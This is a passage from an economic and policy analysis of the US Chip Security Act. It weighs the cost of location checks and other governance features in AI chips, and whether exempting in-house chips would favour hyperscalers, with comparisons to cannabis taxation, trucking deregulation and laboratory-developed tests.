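Operating licences and usage metering are harder to add than location checks, at least if they have to resist a determined owner. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to build such features into AI hardware. Software on the computers that manage the chips is the quickest to add, since outsiders can write it without the chip designer, but it is also the easiest to alter. Changes to firmware, the low-level code inside the chip, are harder to bypass because many chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. An attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat this check by disturbing the chip's voltage as it verifies the signature.

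A separate security processor could also be attached to an existing chip, for example by replacing the card that connects it to the network. This might suit small sellers, because one supplier could spread the cost over several companies' chips. But an attacker may find it easier to detach an added part than one inside the chip. Building the feature into the main silicon gives the best protection, but it needs the most help from the designer and can't be done for chips already sold.

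New silicon also takes the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that adding changes to all the leading designs would take one to four years. They expect it to take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier AI development, based on how fast new chips have displaced old ones. The seller's delay depends only on the design time, but even that could exceed the one-year deadline in the Chip Security Act. Transformer reports that IAPS thinks sellers could have software location checks ready in as little as six months.

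The extra silicon appears to be cheap. Ansari's survey describes licence-checking blocks that would occupy about half a percent of an H100's transistors. Assuming a chip's main piece of silicon costs $300 to make, half a percent adds about $1.50 to *u*. Even if the real cost were ten times higher, it would be only about 0.05% of a $30,000 price.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for a different feature in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They want hardware that can slow a chip down when someone suspects that the AI running on it is dangerous. Using a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, they tested ways of restricting its memory system, such as shrinking a cache or delaying data from it. Cutting a resource to one-eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, depending on the resource and the task. The slowdown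 happens when someone triggers the feature, so it does not count as lost performance for a buyer who never triggers it.

The mechanisms in Ma and colleagues' design add fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store a single bit. Even at 40 transistors each, a high estimate, that is less than a thousandth of one percent of the A100's 54 billion transistors. Ma and colleagues kept the number low by reusing methods that chip engineers already know. The count seems to leave out the cryptographic check that would have to approve each trigger, for which they point to other designs. The design is also only a simulation, and a working chip could have problems that a simulator does not show.

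New silicon is still not cheap for the seller, because the extra transistors are the smallest part of the cost. The designer also has to test the new circuits together with everything else on the chip, and a mistake in a licence lock could disable chips that customers have paid for. That work adds to *F*, so it burdens the startup most. It is also unknown how much the strongest designs would slow the chip. In one of them, a security processor inspects all the data moving in and out of the AI chip, and Ansari notes that the published literature has not addressed the resulting slowdown. Petrie and Aarne list minimal impact on the connections that carry this data as a design goal, not a measured result.

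### What Congress's own estimate leaves out

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which Congress received on 1 May, estimates that the bill's mandates would cost companies less than $214 million a year. It puts the cost to the Bureau of Industry and Security at $12 million over 2026–2031, mainly for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. Both estimates are for the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March.

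The bill could cost Nvidia and its competitors more than this estimate, which covers only "mandates" as defined by the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, the law that requires such estimates. Companies already need a licence to export advanced AI chips, and the government does not have to grant one. The Congressional Budget Office therefore treats any new condition for getting or keeping a licence, including a requirement that the chip have a security mechanism, as part of the existing system. Under the Act, such a condition is not a mandate, however much it costs.

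The $214 million comparison covers only a duty to give the Commerce Department information on request. This duty applies to companies that need no licence themselves but help make, sell or transfer the chips. The analysts expect these companies to have the information readily available. The estimate is reasonable for that duty, but it does not include the cost of location checks, audits or attestations.

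The analysts also expect the government to deny more export licences under the bill. A denied licence can mean a lost sale for a chip seller, and the estimate doesn't include those lost sales either. It includes only the fines from additional violations of export law, and the analysts expect those fines to be insignificant.

### Backdoors and lost orders

Sellers who object to the bill talk more about trust than about engineering costs. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips, and said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

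The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposed the bill as introduced in 2025, makes the argument in more detail. American and allied governments use the same chips as everyone else, so an attacker who broke the location system could learn where those governments' chips are. Any vulnerability would remain in older chips for as long as people used them. The center also expects extra components, power use and processing, and warns that foreign buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers, though it gives no figures for any of this. It cites the precedent of the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 with a built-in entry point for law enforcement. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the following year, and only one commercial phone used it.

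The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), an advocacy document, rejects the comparison with the Clipper chip, which let the government read private messages, because a ping shows only roughly where a chip is. The software would not read customers' data or stop the chip from working. Companies would keep the location records themselves and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The fund adds that Nvidia's monitoring products already collect more sensitive information, such as power use.

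The fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop", which supports the fund's case on feasibility. This public statement is stronger evidence than the private assurance that Representative Foster reported. Neither statement shows whether customers would trust such a feature, though, and one that is easy to build could still put them off.

The fund somewhat overstates its case on kill switches. It says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the passage it quotes only bars interpreting the bill as requiring them. A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one later. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that an early draft put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

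According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a further bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced processors, with each chip having to verify its licence before connecting. The current bill would not impose remote control, but a foreign buyer has reason to suspect that location tracking will lead to it. A chip may stay in service for years, so its buyer has to consider what American law could require over that time.

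Lost orders could easily cost more than the engineering. Suppose a seller of 6 million chips earns $20,000 profit on each, which is also an assumed figure. If 1% of its orders go elsewhere, it loses $1.2 billion, twenty times the $60 million fixed cost in the worked example. This may explain why Nvidia argued so hard against a check that would cost it perhaps $10 a chip. A reliable estimate of the compliance cost gap would therefore need a reliable estimate of the orders lost to distrust, and there is no good one.

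China offers the most obvious evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that officials in Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives in the summer of 2025 over American efforts on location tracking and alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Location tracking was still only a proposal at the time. Nvidia's revenue from sales to Chinese data centres has since fallen to nearly zero, according to an August company statement cited in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. American export limits and China's own policies also affect those sales, so tracking may have had little to do with the fall. Because Nvidia has almost no Chinese data-centre sales left to lose, any new losses would have to come from other countries.

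In those countries, location checks could also increase sales, if O'Gara and colleagues are right that they make wider export controls less necessary. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund agrees, and adds that buyers whom Washington blocks have a strong reason to try Chinese chips. Location checks might replace controls like the November licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. But Commerce might still keep that requirement, because it also targets Chinese companies that rent chips remotely, and location checks would not detect rentals that leave the chips in place.

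Distrust probably affects merchant chips more than in-house ones. A foreign company that buys an H100 expects to control it, and a compulsory report to Nvidia reduces that control, whereas a company that rents a TPU in the cloud has already accepted that Google runs the machine and knows where it is.

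## Whether that cost moves buyers to integrated clouds

The idea that a law can favour companies that make things for themselves is much older than AI chips. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that companies exist because using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts, which a company avoids by directing the work itself. But management gets harder as a company grows, so the company expands only until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying in the market.

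A sales tax changes this balance because it applies to market transactions but not to the same transactions inside a company. Coase argued that such a tax would make existing companies larger and could create companies that had no other reason to exist. He made the same argument about quotas and price controls that exempt goods a company produces for its own use. But he found it hard to believe that such measures explained why companies existed.

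### A mandate as a tax on sales

A mandate triggered by sale would work much like a sales tax. Nvidia would pay for the governance feature when it sold a chip to Microsoft, but Google would pay nothing when it installed a TPU in its own data centre. Unlike a sales tax, which is the same percentage for every seller, the compliance cost gap is probably much larger for a startup than for Nvidia. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would have this effect only narrowly, since it starts with export and could let American operators attest instead.

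A mandate triggered by a sale could treat identical chips differently. *TPUv7*, an analysis by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a deal in which the AI developer Anthropic committed to buy 400,000 Ironwood TPUs from Broadcom for about $10 billion and rent another 600,000 through Google Cloud. The mandate would cover the purchased chips but not the rented ones. A 1% cost gap passed on to Anthropic in full would add about $100 million to the purchase and nothing to the rental, which would give Google a reason to rent out TPUs instead of selling them.

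Coase's reasoning also implies that the tax would change only the transactions that cost about the same either way. A neocloud without chip designers won't start designing chips to avoid a 1% tax. Google already trains Gemini, its main family of AI models, entirely on TPUs, so the tax wouldn't change that choice. The mandate would matter most to a hyperscaler that has its own chip and finds it about equal to Nvidia's for a particular job.

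### How an exempt company gains

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman 1983) explains why a company can profit when its competitors' costs go up. A rival with higher costs produces less, so the company can immediately raise its price or take some of the rival's customers, even if the rival stays in the market. Selling at a loss to drive out a rival, by contrast, gives up money now for an uncertain gain later. One example in the paper is mandatory product standards, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company virtually nothing. The paper deals with deliberate strategies, but an exempt company gains whether or not it helped bring about the rule.

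Their model has one dominant company that sets the price and many small rivals that follow it. If the dominant company keeps its output the same, the model implies that the market price rises by

Δ*p* = Δ*m* / (1 + *ε*/(*kη*))

Δ*m* is the increase in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, and *k* is their combined share of the market. The elasticities *ε* and *η* measure how strongly buyers cut back and rivals expand, respectively, when the price rises. If the rivals have half the market, *ε* is 1 and *η* is 2, the price rises by half the increase in the rivals' cost. The exempt company keeps the whole price increase as profit because its own costs haven't changed.

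The model fits the rental market fairly well, since hyperscalers are large and neoclouds are small, although hyperscalers also rent out chips that the mandate would cover. Nvidia dominates the chip market, and it could gain even from a mandate with no exemptions, because its cost per chip would be far lower than a startup's.

In Salop and Scheffman's theory, prices respond to variable costs, which rise with each unit produced. Hviid and Olczak extend the theory to fixed costs in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. A one-off engineering cost doesn't change a company's most profitable price, because the company pays the same amount however many chips it sells. But it reduces profit, and a company that can't cover it will leave the market or never enter. So Nvidia would have little reason to raise its prices because of the $60 million of engineering in the worked example, and more reason to raise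 them because of inspections, which cost more as it sells more chips.

### From the cost of a chip to the price of an hour

The effect on cloud customers can be estimated in two steps:

rise in rental price = *ρ* × *s* × *g*

shift in demand = *e* × rise in rental price

Here *ρ* is the pass-through, *s* is the chip's share of the cost of renting out computing power, and *g* is the compliance cost gap as a percentage of the chip's price. The cross-price elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which demand for in-house chips grows when merchant chips cost 1% more to rent. The formula assumes the cloud adds all of its own extra cost to the rental price.

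A reasonable high estimate for *s* is 60%. Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that servers account for that share of the cost of owning and running a one-gigawatt AI data centre. The AI chips' own share is lower because servers contain other parts. The estimate is for an American hyperscaler's data centre filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems, and a neocloud's costs may differ. The brokerage Bernstein arrives at a similar share of the up-front cost. It puts a GB200 rack at about $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million, or 58%, is compute hardware, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

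No published measurement of *e* for AI chips seems to exist, so the table uses two assumed values. It takes 60% for *s* throughout.

| Case | Pass-through | Rise in rental price | Shift if *e* = 1 | Shift if *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large seller, 1% gap | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Large seller, 1% gap | 25% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| Startup, 20% gap | 100% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Startup, 20% gap | 25% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

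A 1% gap is already pessimistic for Nvidia, because it would probably take a slowdown of about 1% to produce it. Even with that gap, the largest shift in the table is 1.2%. If in-house chips supplied 25% of all rented computing power, which is also an assumption, that shift would raise their share to about 25.3%.

The startup's 24% is much larger, but it applies only to customers choosing between the startup's chips and in-house ones. A startup that sells 10,000 chips has few such customers, and some of those who leave would go to Nvidia. The rest would add little to Google's business.

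The startup's loss could be severe because its cost per chip rises as it loses orders. Suppose it tries to recover the whole $60 million through its price, and each 1% rise in the rental price reduces its orders by 2%. It loses 24% of them at first, which leaves 7,600 chips to cover the fixed cost, so it has to raise the price again. Orders eventually settle at 6,000 chips, each with $10,000 of compliance cost. If each 1% rise reduced orders by 2.1% instead, no price increase would recover the $60 million. The startup would have to accept a lower margin, or its investors might decide not to launch the chip.

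### Differences that already exist

A 0.6% increase in rental prices is small compared with existing cost differences. In November 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that, per chip, owning and running a TPU cost Google about 44% less than an Nvidia GB200 server. Nvidia charges about four times what its hardware costs to make, while Google pays Broadcom a much smaller margin. Outside customers also pay Google's margin, and for them the TPU's advantage is up to about 30% over the GB200 and 41% over the newer GB300. If a mandate raised the cost of a GB200 by 0.6%, Google's advantage would grow from 44% to 44.3%.

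A cheaper chip saves money only if it does enough work. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10% below the GB200's, and no chip reaches its peak in practice. Patel and colleagues use 30% of peak as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia chips. At Anthropic's estimated rental price of $1.60 an hour, a TPU would need to reach only 19% of peak to match the GB300 on cost. These figures come from a cost model that SemiAnalysis sells, so outsiders can't easily check them.

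Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, also for SemiAnalysis, ran Qwen3.5, an open Chinese language model, on Google's Ironwood TPU and two Nvidia chips. At 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for each user, the TPU cost $0.181 per million tokens, 19% less than Nvidia's B200 and 34% less than its B300. Ibarra and colleagues measured the speed but took the hourly costs from SemiAnalysis's own model. SemiAnalysis is also helping Google improve the TPU software, and the test did not include Rubin, Nvidia's newest system.

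Nvidia does better on some work. In the same tests, the B200 was cheaper when the typical response took about 30 seconds. Nvidia also leads when the model uses less precise four-bit numbers, which Ironwood doesn't support directly. When different Nvidia chips handled reading prompts and writing answers, a GB300 system delivered about 30% more work per dollar over part of the range. The TPU's advantage varies by tens of percentage points with the task. A 0.6% increase would change the choice only where the two are nearly equal, as Coase's argument about marginal transactions suggests.

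### Why few buyers would move

Nvidia has plenty of room to absorb a compliance cost. In the textbook case, a monopolist with a straight-line demand curve passes on half of any increase in unit cost, and recent evidence suggests that Nvidia passes on less at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia is absorbing higher component and manufacturing costs to honour prices it has already agreed. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. Absorbing all of a 1% compliance cost would lower that margin by about one more percentage point.

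Nvidia plans new prices for its next fiscal year, which starts in early 2027, to recover some of these costs. It may therefore pass on almost none of the cost for chips already on order and a substantial share for later ones. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from custom chips, Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, avoided the question.

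Other sellers have less room than Nvidia to absorb a compliance cost. Morgan Stanley expects Google to earn a 30% gross margin on TPUs it sells to outsiders, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. A compliance cost equal to 20% of the price would use up two-thirds of that margin but only about a quarter of Nvidia's. TPUs that Google kept and rented out would be exempt, so the cost would fall only on its newer business of selling them.

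The chip shortage limits buyers' movement even more than Nvidia's margins do. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand rental capacity in early 2026 as sold out for every GPU type, despite price increases. By November, customers renewing multi-year rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Rental rates for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction. When capacity is this scarce, the rental price depends mostly on what customers will pay, so the cloud absorbs most of a 0.6% cost increase.

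Customers who wanted to switch to TPUs might not find enough of them either. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that Google's main bottleneck was electric power. Nvidia has also committed $390 billion to suppliers for future components and manufacturing capacity, which limits what its competitors can buy. That commitment also gives Nvidia a strong reason to absorb a compliance cost rather than lose the orders those supplies are meant to fill. But the shortage could end before a mandate takes effect, and buyers would then be freer to respond to small price differences.

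Software keeps many customers with Nvidia too. Developers have written most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and far fewer outside developers know how to program TPUs. Google is trying to change this with TorchTPU, which lets programs written in PyTorch, the most popular AI framework, run on TPUs more directly. TorchTPU was still in private testing in early September. Preparing Qwen3.5 and the software that serves it took hundreds of hours of engineering, according to Ibarra and colleagues, although much of that work should carry over to other models.

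If adapting a customer's software costs $1 million, a 0.6% price difference would cover that only after the customer had spent about $167 million on computing power. Anthropic spends far more than that and employs engineers who used to work on TPUs at Google, so it can switch much more easily than a small company.

Buyers already tolerate price differences much larger than 0.6%. The consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) finds that smaller clouds such as Lambda and Nebius charge roughly 40% to 70% less than the hyperscalers' on-demand prices for identical hardware. Some of that difference presumably pays for other services, and large customers negotiate discounts. Still, customers who accept such a gap are unlikely to leave a neocloud over a 0.6% increase. Even a 12% increase would only reduce a 40% discount to about 33%.

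Nvidia is also an investor in CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and several other neoclouds, and Patel and colleagues argue that this gives these companies a notable incentive to avoid TPUs and AMD chips. Nvidia can also help customers with finance instead of cutting prices. According to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026), Nvidia's maximum exposure from guarantees for data-centre projects had reached $118 billion by the end of October. Kress has since said that Nvidia will be more selective about whom it supports.

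### The hyperscalers' own Nvidia bills

The hyperscalers would also pay part of the cost. They bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre products that Nvidia sold in the quarter to late October, so a 1% price increase would cost them about $600 million a quarter and everyone else about $475 million. Nvidia's hyperscale category probably includes more companies than Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs* notes that Google has to keep buying from Nvidia because cloud customers still expect access to Nvidia hardware.

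The benefit to a cloud therefore depends on the share of its computing power that comes from its own chips. If that share is *k*, a mandate that adds 0.6% to the cost of merchant computing raises the cloud's average cost by roughly (1 − *k*) × 0.6%. The increase would be 0.15% for a cloud that gets three-quarters of its capacity from in-house chips and 0.54% for one that gets a tenth, close to the 0.6% for a neocloud with none. Patel and colleagues described Microsoft's chip programme as struggling, so the exemption would probably help Google much more than Microsoft.

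### What could make the effect larger

Neoclouds could pay more of the cost than hyperscalers, even on the same Nvidia chip. In estimating who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers pay lower prices than the average customer. A buyer that can credibly turn to another chip has more bargaining power. According to Patel and colleagues, OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it had used any TPUs. They think Nvidia prefers to invest in such customers rather than cut prices, which protects its margins, although The Decoder describes OpenAI's saving as a lower price.

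An exemption would make in-house chips slightly more attractive to hyperscalers and so strengthen their threat to buy fewer Nvidia chips. If Nvidia passed on all of a 1% cost to neoclouds but only half to hyperscalers, renting out an Nvidia chip would cost a neocloud 0.6% more and a hyperscaler 0.3% more. The neocloud would become less competitive even among customers who insist on Nvidia chips.

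The gap could also widen if Congress tightens the rules. GPU clusters last four or five years and in-house chips take years to design, so a hyperscaler deciding whether to fund a chip has to estimate the compliance cost gap years ahead. If it sees a three-in-four chance that the gap stays at 1% and a one-in-four chance that it rises to 9%, the expected gap is 3%. Representative Foster's plan for mandatory operating licences gives buyers some reason to expect a larger gap, but only if the later law also exempts in-house chips. A hyperscaler that expected Congress to close the exemption would gain little by designing a chip to qualify for it.

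Delay could move more buyers than price. Google's Ironwood became generally available about a year after Blackwell, Nvidia's comparable generation. If new silicon for a governance feature delayed Nvidia's next launch by six months while Google's stayed on schedule, a similar lead would shrink by half. Nvidia's Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of production shipments, so even a short delay would affect far more revenue than the amount spent on engineering in the worked example.

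Some customers would wait or buy more of the older Nvidia chips. Others might sign multi-year deals to rent TPUs, as Meta did with Google, according to a February report in The Decoder. A customer that switched during the delay would have paid to adapt its software to TPUs, so it would have less reason to return when the new Nvidia chip arrived.

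## What happened when other industries exempted in-house production

No mandate on AI chips has been in force long enough for anyone to study its effects. But other industries have had rules that applied to sellers and exempted companies doing the same work for themselves, and researchers have measured some of the results. The best evidence comes from a cannabis tax in Washington State, because the tax ended suddenly and the state had records of every plant. American trucking has a longer record, but it is harder to interpret. There are almost no figures on medical tests, but they are legally the closest to rented computing power.

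### A tax on cannabis sales

Washington's legal cannabis market opened in July 2014 with three types of company. Cultivators grew the plants, manufacturers dried and packaged them, and retailers sold them to the public. The state took 25% of the revenue from every sale, including sales between these companies. Retailers had to stay independent, but a company could hold both a cultivation and a manufacturing licence, and it paid no tax when it passed plants from one side of the business to the other. This tax was close to the sales tax in Coase's argument.

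On 1 July 2015 the state replaced the tax with a single 37% tax at the shop. The legislature had passed the change only four days earlier, so companies had almost no time to prepare. Hansen, Miller and Weber (2021), in *Vertical Integration and Production Inefficiency*, used the change to measure how far the old tax had pushed companies to both grow and process the crop. The state tracks each plant from the grower to the shop, so the researchers could see whether the same company had grown and processed each batch. They compared sales in the months before and after the reform, leaving out the first six weeks because manufacturers need about that long to process a harvest.

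Before the reform, about 94% of the cannabis that reached shops came from companies that had both grown and processed it. That share fell by 4.6 percentage points soon after the tax ended. Hansen and colleagues ran the same calculation on data from a year later, when the tax did not change, and found a difference of about zero, so the time of year is unlikely to explain the fall.

Existing companies had already paid for both sets of equipment, so they had little reason to abandon either. New companies could choose freely, and the integrated share among those that entered after the reform was 7.5 points lower than among earlier entrants. Adding the immediate fall gives a long-run decline of 12.1 points. This gap between old and new companies persisted through the whole year of data, and Hansen and colleagues think the market will probably always be more integrated than if the state had never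 imposed the tax.

An exemption for in-house chips could have a similar lasting effect. If Microsoft expanded its chip programme because of the exemption, it would still have the engineers and designs if Congress later ended the exemption. However, the tax explains only a small part of the integration in Washington. Even among the new companies, which never paid the tax, more than 85% of production was integrated.

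The tax also reduced output. Indoor growers planted 22.9% more after it ended, and nearly all of the increase came from growers that sold plants to other manufacturers. Under the tax, a company that could grow more than it could dry and package had to either sell the surplus with the tax added or not grow it, and many chose not to grow it. Google would face a similar choice under a mandate triggered by sale if it could get more TPUs than its data centres had the electricity to run, because selling the surplus would add the compliance cost.

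Small manufacturers suffered most from the tax. Those with little or no growing capacity of their own had to buy plants, so they could not avoid it. When the tax ended, the share of their product from outside growers rose by more than 15 points and their total sales rose by about 80%. The change for larger manufacturers was too small to distinguish from zero. In the chip market, neoclouds are in the same position as the small manufacturers because they have no chips of their own.

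The tax burden in Washington was much larger than anything likely for Nvidia. A seller that hands over 25% of its price has to charge 33% more to keep the same revenue, whereas the previous section's pessimistic cost gap for Nvidia was 1%. Growers and manufacturers could not pass on the whole tax. *The Taxation of Recreational Marijuana* (Hansen, Miller and Weber, 2017), an earlier paper on the same reform, estimated that consumers bore 44% of the burden.

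Integrating was also much easier in Washington. A manufacturer could start growing its own plants within months, though the licence, building and lights were expensive, whereas a cloud company needs hundreds of specialised engineers and several years to develop its own AI chip. Because so many companies competed at each stage, Hansen and colleagues doubt that any of them integrated to weaken rivals. That motive is more plausible in the cloud market, where a few very large companies supply both themselves and their competitors' customers.

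### Trucks that carried their owners' goods

From 1935 to 1980 the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, regulated companies that hauled other people's goods across state lines. A carrier needed permission for each route and class of goods, and existing carriers could contest its application, so new competitors were rare (Hubbard 1998, *Governance Structure in the Deregulated Trucking Industry*). The agency generally set minimum prices, and carriers could review each other's rates without breaking antitrust law (Hubbard 1998).

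Companies that hauled only their own goods, such as Wal-Mart and General Motors, were called private carriers and were exempt, unlike for-hire carriers. But a private fleet generally couldn't carry another company's goods, even to avoid driving home empty, and it couldn't hire drivers who owned their trucks. A chip mandate triggered by sale would be more generous to in-house producers, because Google could rent out time on exempt TPUs to anyone, which is like letting Wal-Mart carry other shops' goods at unregulated prices.

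The regulation probably made for-hire trucking much more expensive. Econlib, an online economics library, reports that rates for full truckloads fell by about 25% after inflation between 1977 and 1982, as the federal government loosened its rules and then removed most of them. If deregulation caused the whole fall, regulation had raised rates by about a third, almost exactly the burden that Washington's tax put on cannabis. The recessions of 1980–82 must have caused some of the fall, so the burden was probably smaller. Many states kept their own trucking rules after 1980, and a Federal Trade Commission working paper by Daniel and Kleit found that these generally raised rates too.

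Over the longer term, the record is mixed on whether companies gave up their own trucks once for-hire carriers became cheaper, as many analysts expected. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, claimed in an early paper that this was already happening. *The Balance Between Private and For-Hire Carriage* (Burks, Monaco and Myers-Kuykindall, 2004) used a Census Bureau survey, sent to more than 100,000 truck owners every five years, to calculate how much of the country's heavy trucking each type of carrier did.

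| Private carriage's share of | 1977 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| All heavy trucks | 61.7% | 64.9% |
| All miles | 44.6% | 42.0% |
| Local miles (mostly within 50 miles of base) | 63.0% | 77.7% |
| Long-haul miles (over 200 miles from base) | 28.2% | 24.5% |

Private fleets had a larger share of trucks in 1997 than before deregulation, but a slightly smaller share of miles. Their share of miles fell mainly in long-haul work, where the federal rules had applied most often. Nearly all of the long-haul decline came between 1982 and 1987, when the private share fell from about 28.6% to 23.8%, before recovering a little.

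The share of long-haul miles fell from 28.2% to 24.5%, a drop of about 13% of the starting share. The long-run fall in Washington was, by coincidence, proportionally about the same. The trucking figure is much weaker evidence because Burks and colleagues only describe trends and don't isolate the effect of regulation.

Local trucking went strongly the other way, and state regulation may be part of the reason. About 30 states still regulated for-hire trucking within their borders after 1980, many of them until a federal law stopped them in 1995. For-hire carriers could now work freely between states but not always within them, so they had a reason to move their trucks to long hauls. According to another Cato Institute paper, some truckers crossed state lines to avoid the states' rate rules. This is only a guess, though, and for-hire carriers might have specialised in long hauls anyway, because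 they can find a paying load for the return trip more easily than private fleets can.

Hubbard studied the same survey but counted only the tractors that pull trailers. Companies used 51.2% of these to haul their own goods in 1982, 50.1% in 1987 and 54.6% in 1992. For refrigerated trailers, the share fell from 53.7% in 1982 to 45.3% in 1987, then recovered to 51.1% by 1992. A rise in private carriage more than ten years after federal price regulation ended is hard to attribute to the exemption.

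On-board computers complicate the evidence further. Fewer than 1% of these trucks had them in 1987, but about 20% did by 1992. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2002) found that driver-monitoring features made private fleets more attractive, while features that helped dispatchers find loads favoured for-hire carriers.

In Hubbard's statistical model for 1992, which compares trucks that work at similar distances, the type of trailer made far more difference to whether a truck carried its owner's goods than the total change over time. The model predicts a 47% chance of this for a truck pulling a basic van and 77% for one pulling a specialised trailer, such as those for logs or livestock. Hubbard's explanation is that a hired carrier that buys a specialised trailer may have only one customer nearby, who can then force the carrier's price down. The shipper therefore often has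 to buy the trailer itself. An Nvidia chip is more like a basic van, since thousands of companies can use it and its owner never depends on one of them.

Deregulation also let private fleets carry other companies' goods and hire independent drivers. This made private fleets more attractive just as for-hire carriers were getting cheaper, so the small overall shift probably understates what the exemption had been worth. On the other hand, starting a private fleet is far easier than designing a chip, since a company needs only to buy trucks and hire drivers.

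### Tests that laboratories make for themselves

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the diagnostic test kits that companies sell to hospitals and laboratories. For decades it also claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests but mostly chose not to use it. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA’s Attempt to Regulate Lab-Developed Tests Struck Down in Federal Court* defines these as tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The laboratory generally doesn't sell the test itself. Doctors send it patients' samples and get the results back, much as Google's cloud customers send their work to TPUs they don't own.

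Under a 1988 law, another federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, oversees the quality of laboratories' work. But laboratories could offer high-risk tests without the FDA approval that kit makers needed before selling similar ones.

Kit makers and their allies wanted the same rules for kits and laboratory-developed tests. In 2008 the biotechnology company Genentech petitioned the FDA to hold laboratory-developed tests to the same standards as kits when doctors use the results to choose a drug. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, later supported the VALID Act, a bill that would have put both kinds of test under one system, but Congress did not pass it.

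The FDA then tried to remove the difference. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased out its policy of leaving laboratories alone, in five stages starting in May 2025, according to McCarter & English's *Texas District Court Vacates FDA’s Final Rule* (2025). Two associations representing laboratories and their professionals sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the whole rule, a few weeks before the first stage. The court's main reason, according to Venable's *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s LDT Final Rule* (2025), was that Congress had given oversight of laboratory testing to the Medicare agency, not the FDA. The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally withdrew the rule that September.

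The laboratories' case depended on the distinction between products and services. ACLA's *Federal Court Vacates FDA Rule on Laboratory Developed Testing Services*, a statement from one of the associations that sued, describes the tests as professional services that the FDA had tried to regulate as devices. The Commerce Department made a similar distinction for chips until its November 2026 rule on remote access. If an agency extended a mandate from sold chips to rented ones without clear authorization from Congress, a cloud company could bring a similar case.

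No published study seems to measure how many tests laboratories make themselves only because kits face stricter rules. But approval is mostly a fixed cost, which sales of a kit for a rare disease might never cover. Laboratories therefore have the strongest reason to make their own tests for the rarest conditions.

The exemption for laboratories mainly helps producers of small numbers of tests, who could not afford the fixed cost, whereas an exemption for in-house chips would mainly help Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which could easily afford it. Medicine also has far more in-house producers, because it is much easier for a hospital laboratory to develop a test than for a cloud company to develop a chip.

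Article 5(5) of the EU's 2017 regulation on diagnostics lets health institutions, such as hospitals, make and use their own tests without going through most of the process for commercial kits, but only under certain conditions. The strictest is that the institution has to justify that its patients' needs cannot be met, or cannot be met well enough, "by an equivalent device available on the market", in the wording given by the Association for Laboratory Medicine, a British professional body.

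Most of the conditions started in May 2024, according to a summary by the European Society of Endocrinology. The EU set a later date for the condition on equivalent kits and has since postponed it to the end of 2030. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting that condition. The Association for Laboratory Medicine notes that the same proposal would let institutions transfer in-house tests to each other when patient safety or public health calls for it. The proposal would also cover some central laboratories that make tests only for clinical trials, as long as they don't produce them on an industrial scale or sell them, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*.

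Cobbaert and Zima (2026) argue in *EFLM position statement on the proposed 2025/0404(COD) IVDR Amendment of Article 5.5* that the regulation has had serious side effects. Writing for the European Federation of Laboratory Medicine, which represents the people who make in-house tests, they say that thousands of tests disappeared during the transition to the new rules, that small companies and institutions with in-house tests suffered disproportionately, and that the restrictions in Article 5(5) were particularly harmful for rare diseases. The condition on equivalent kits has not yet taken effect, so any damage so far must come from the other conditions or from laboratories preparing for that one.

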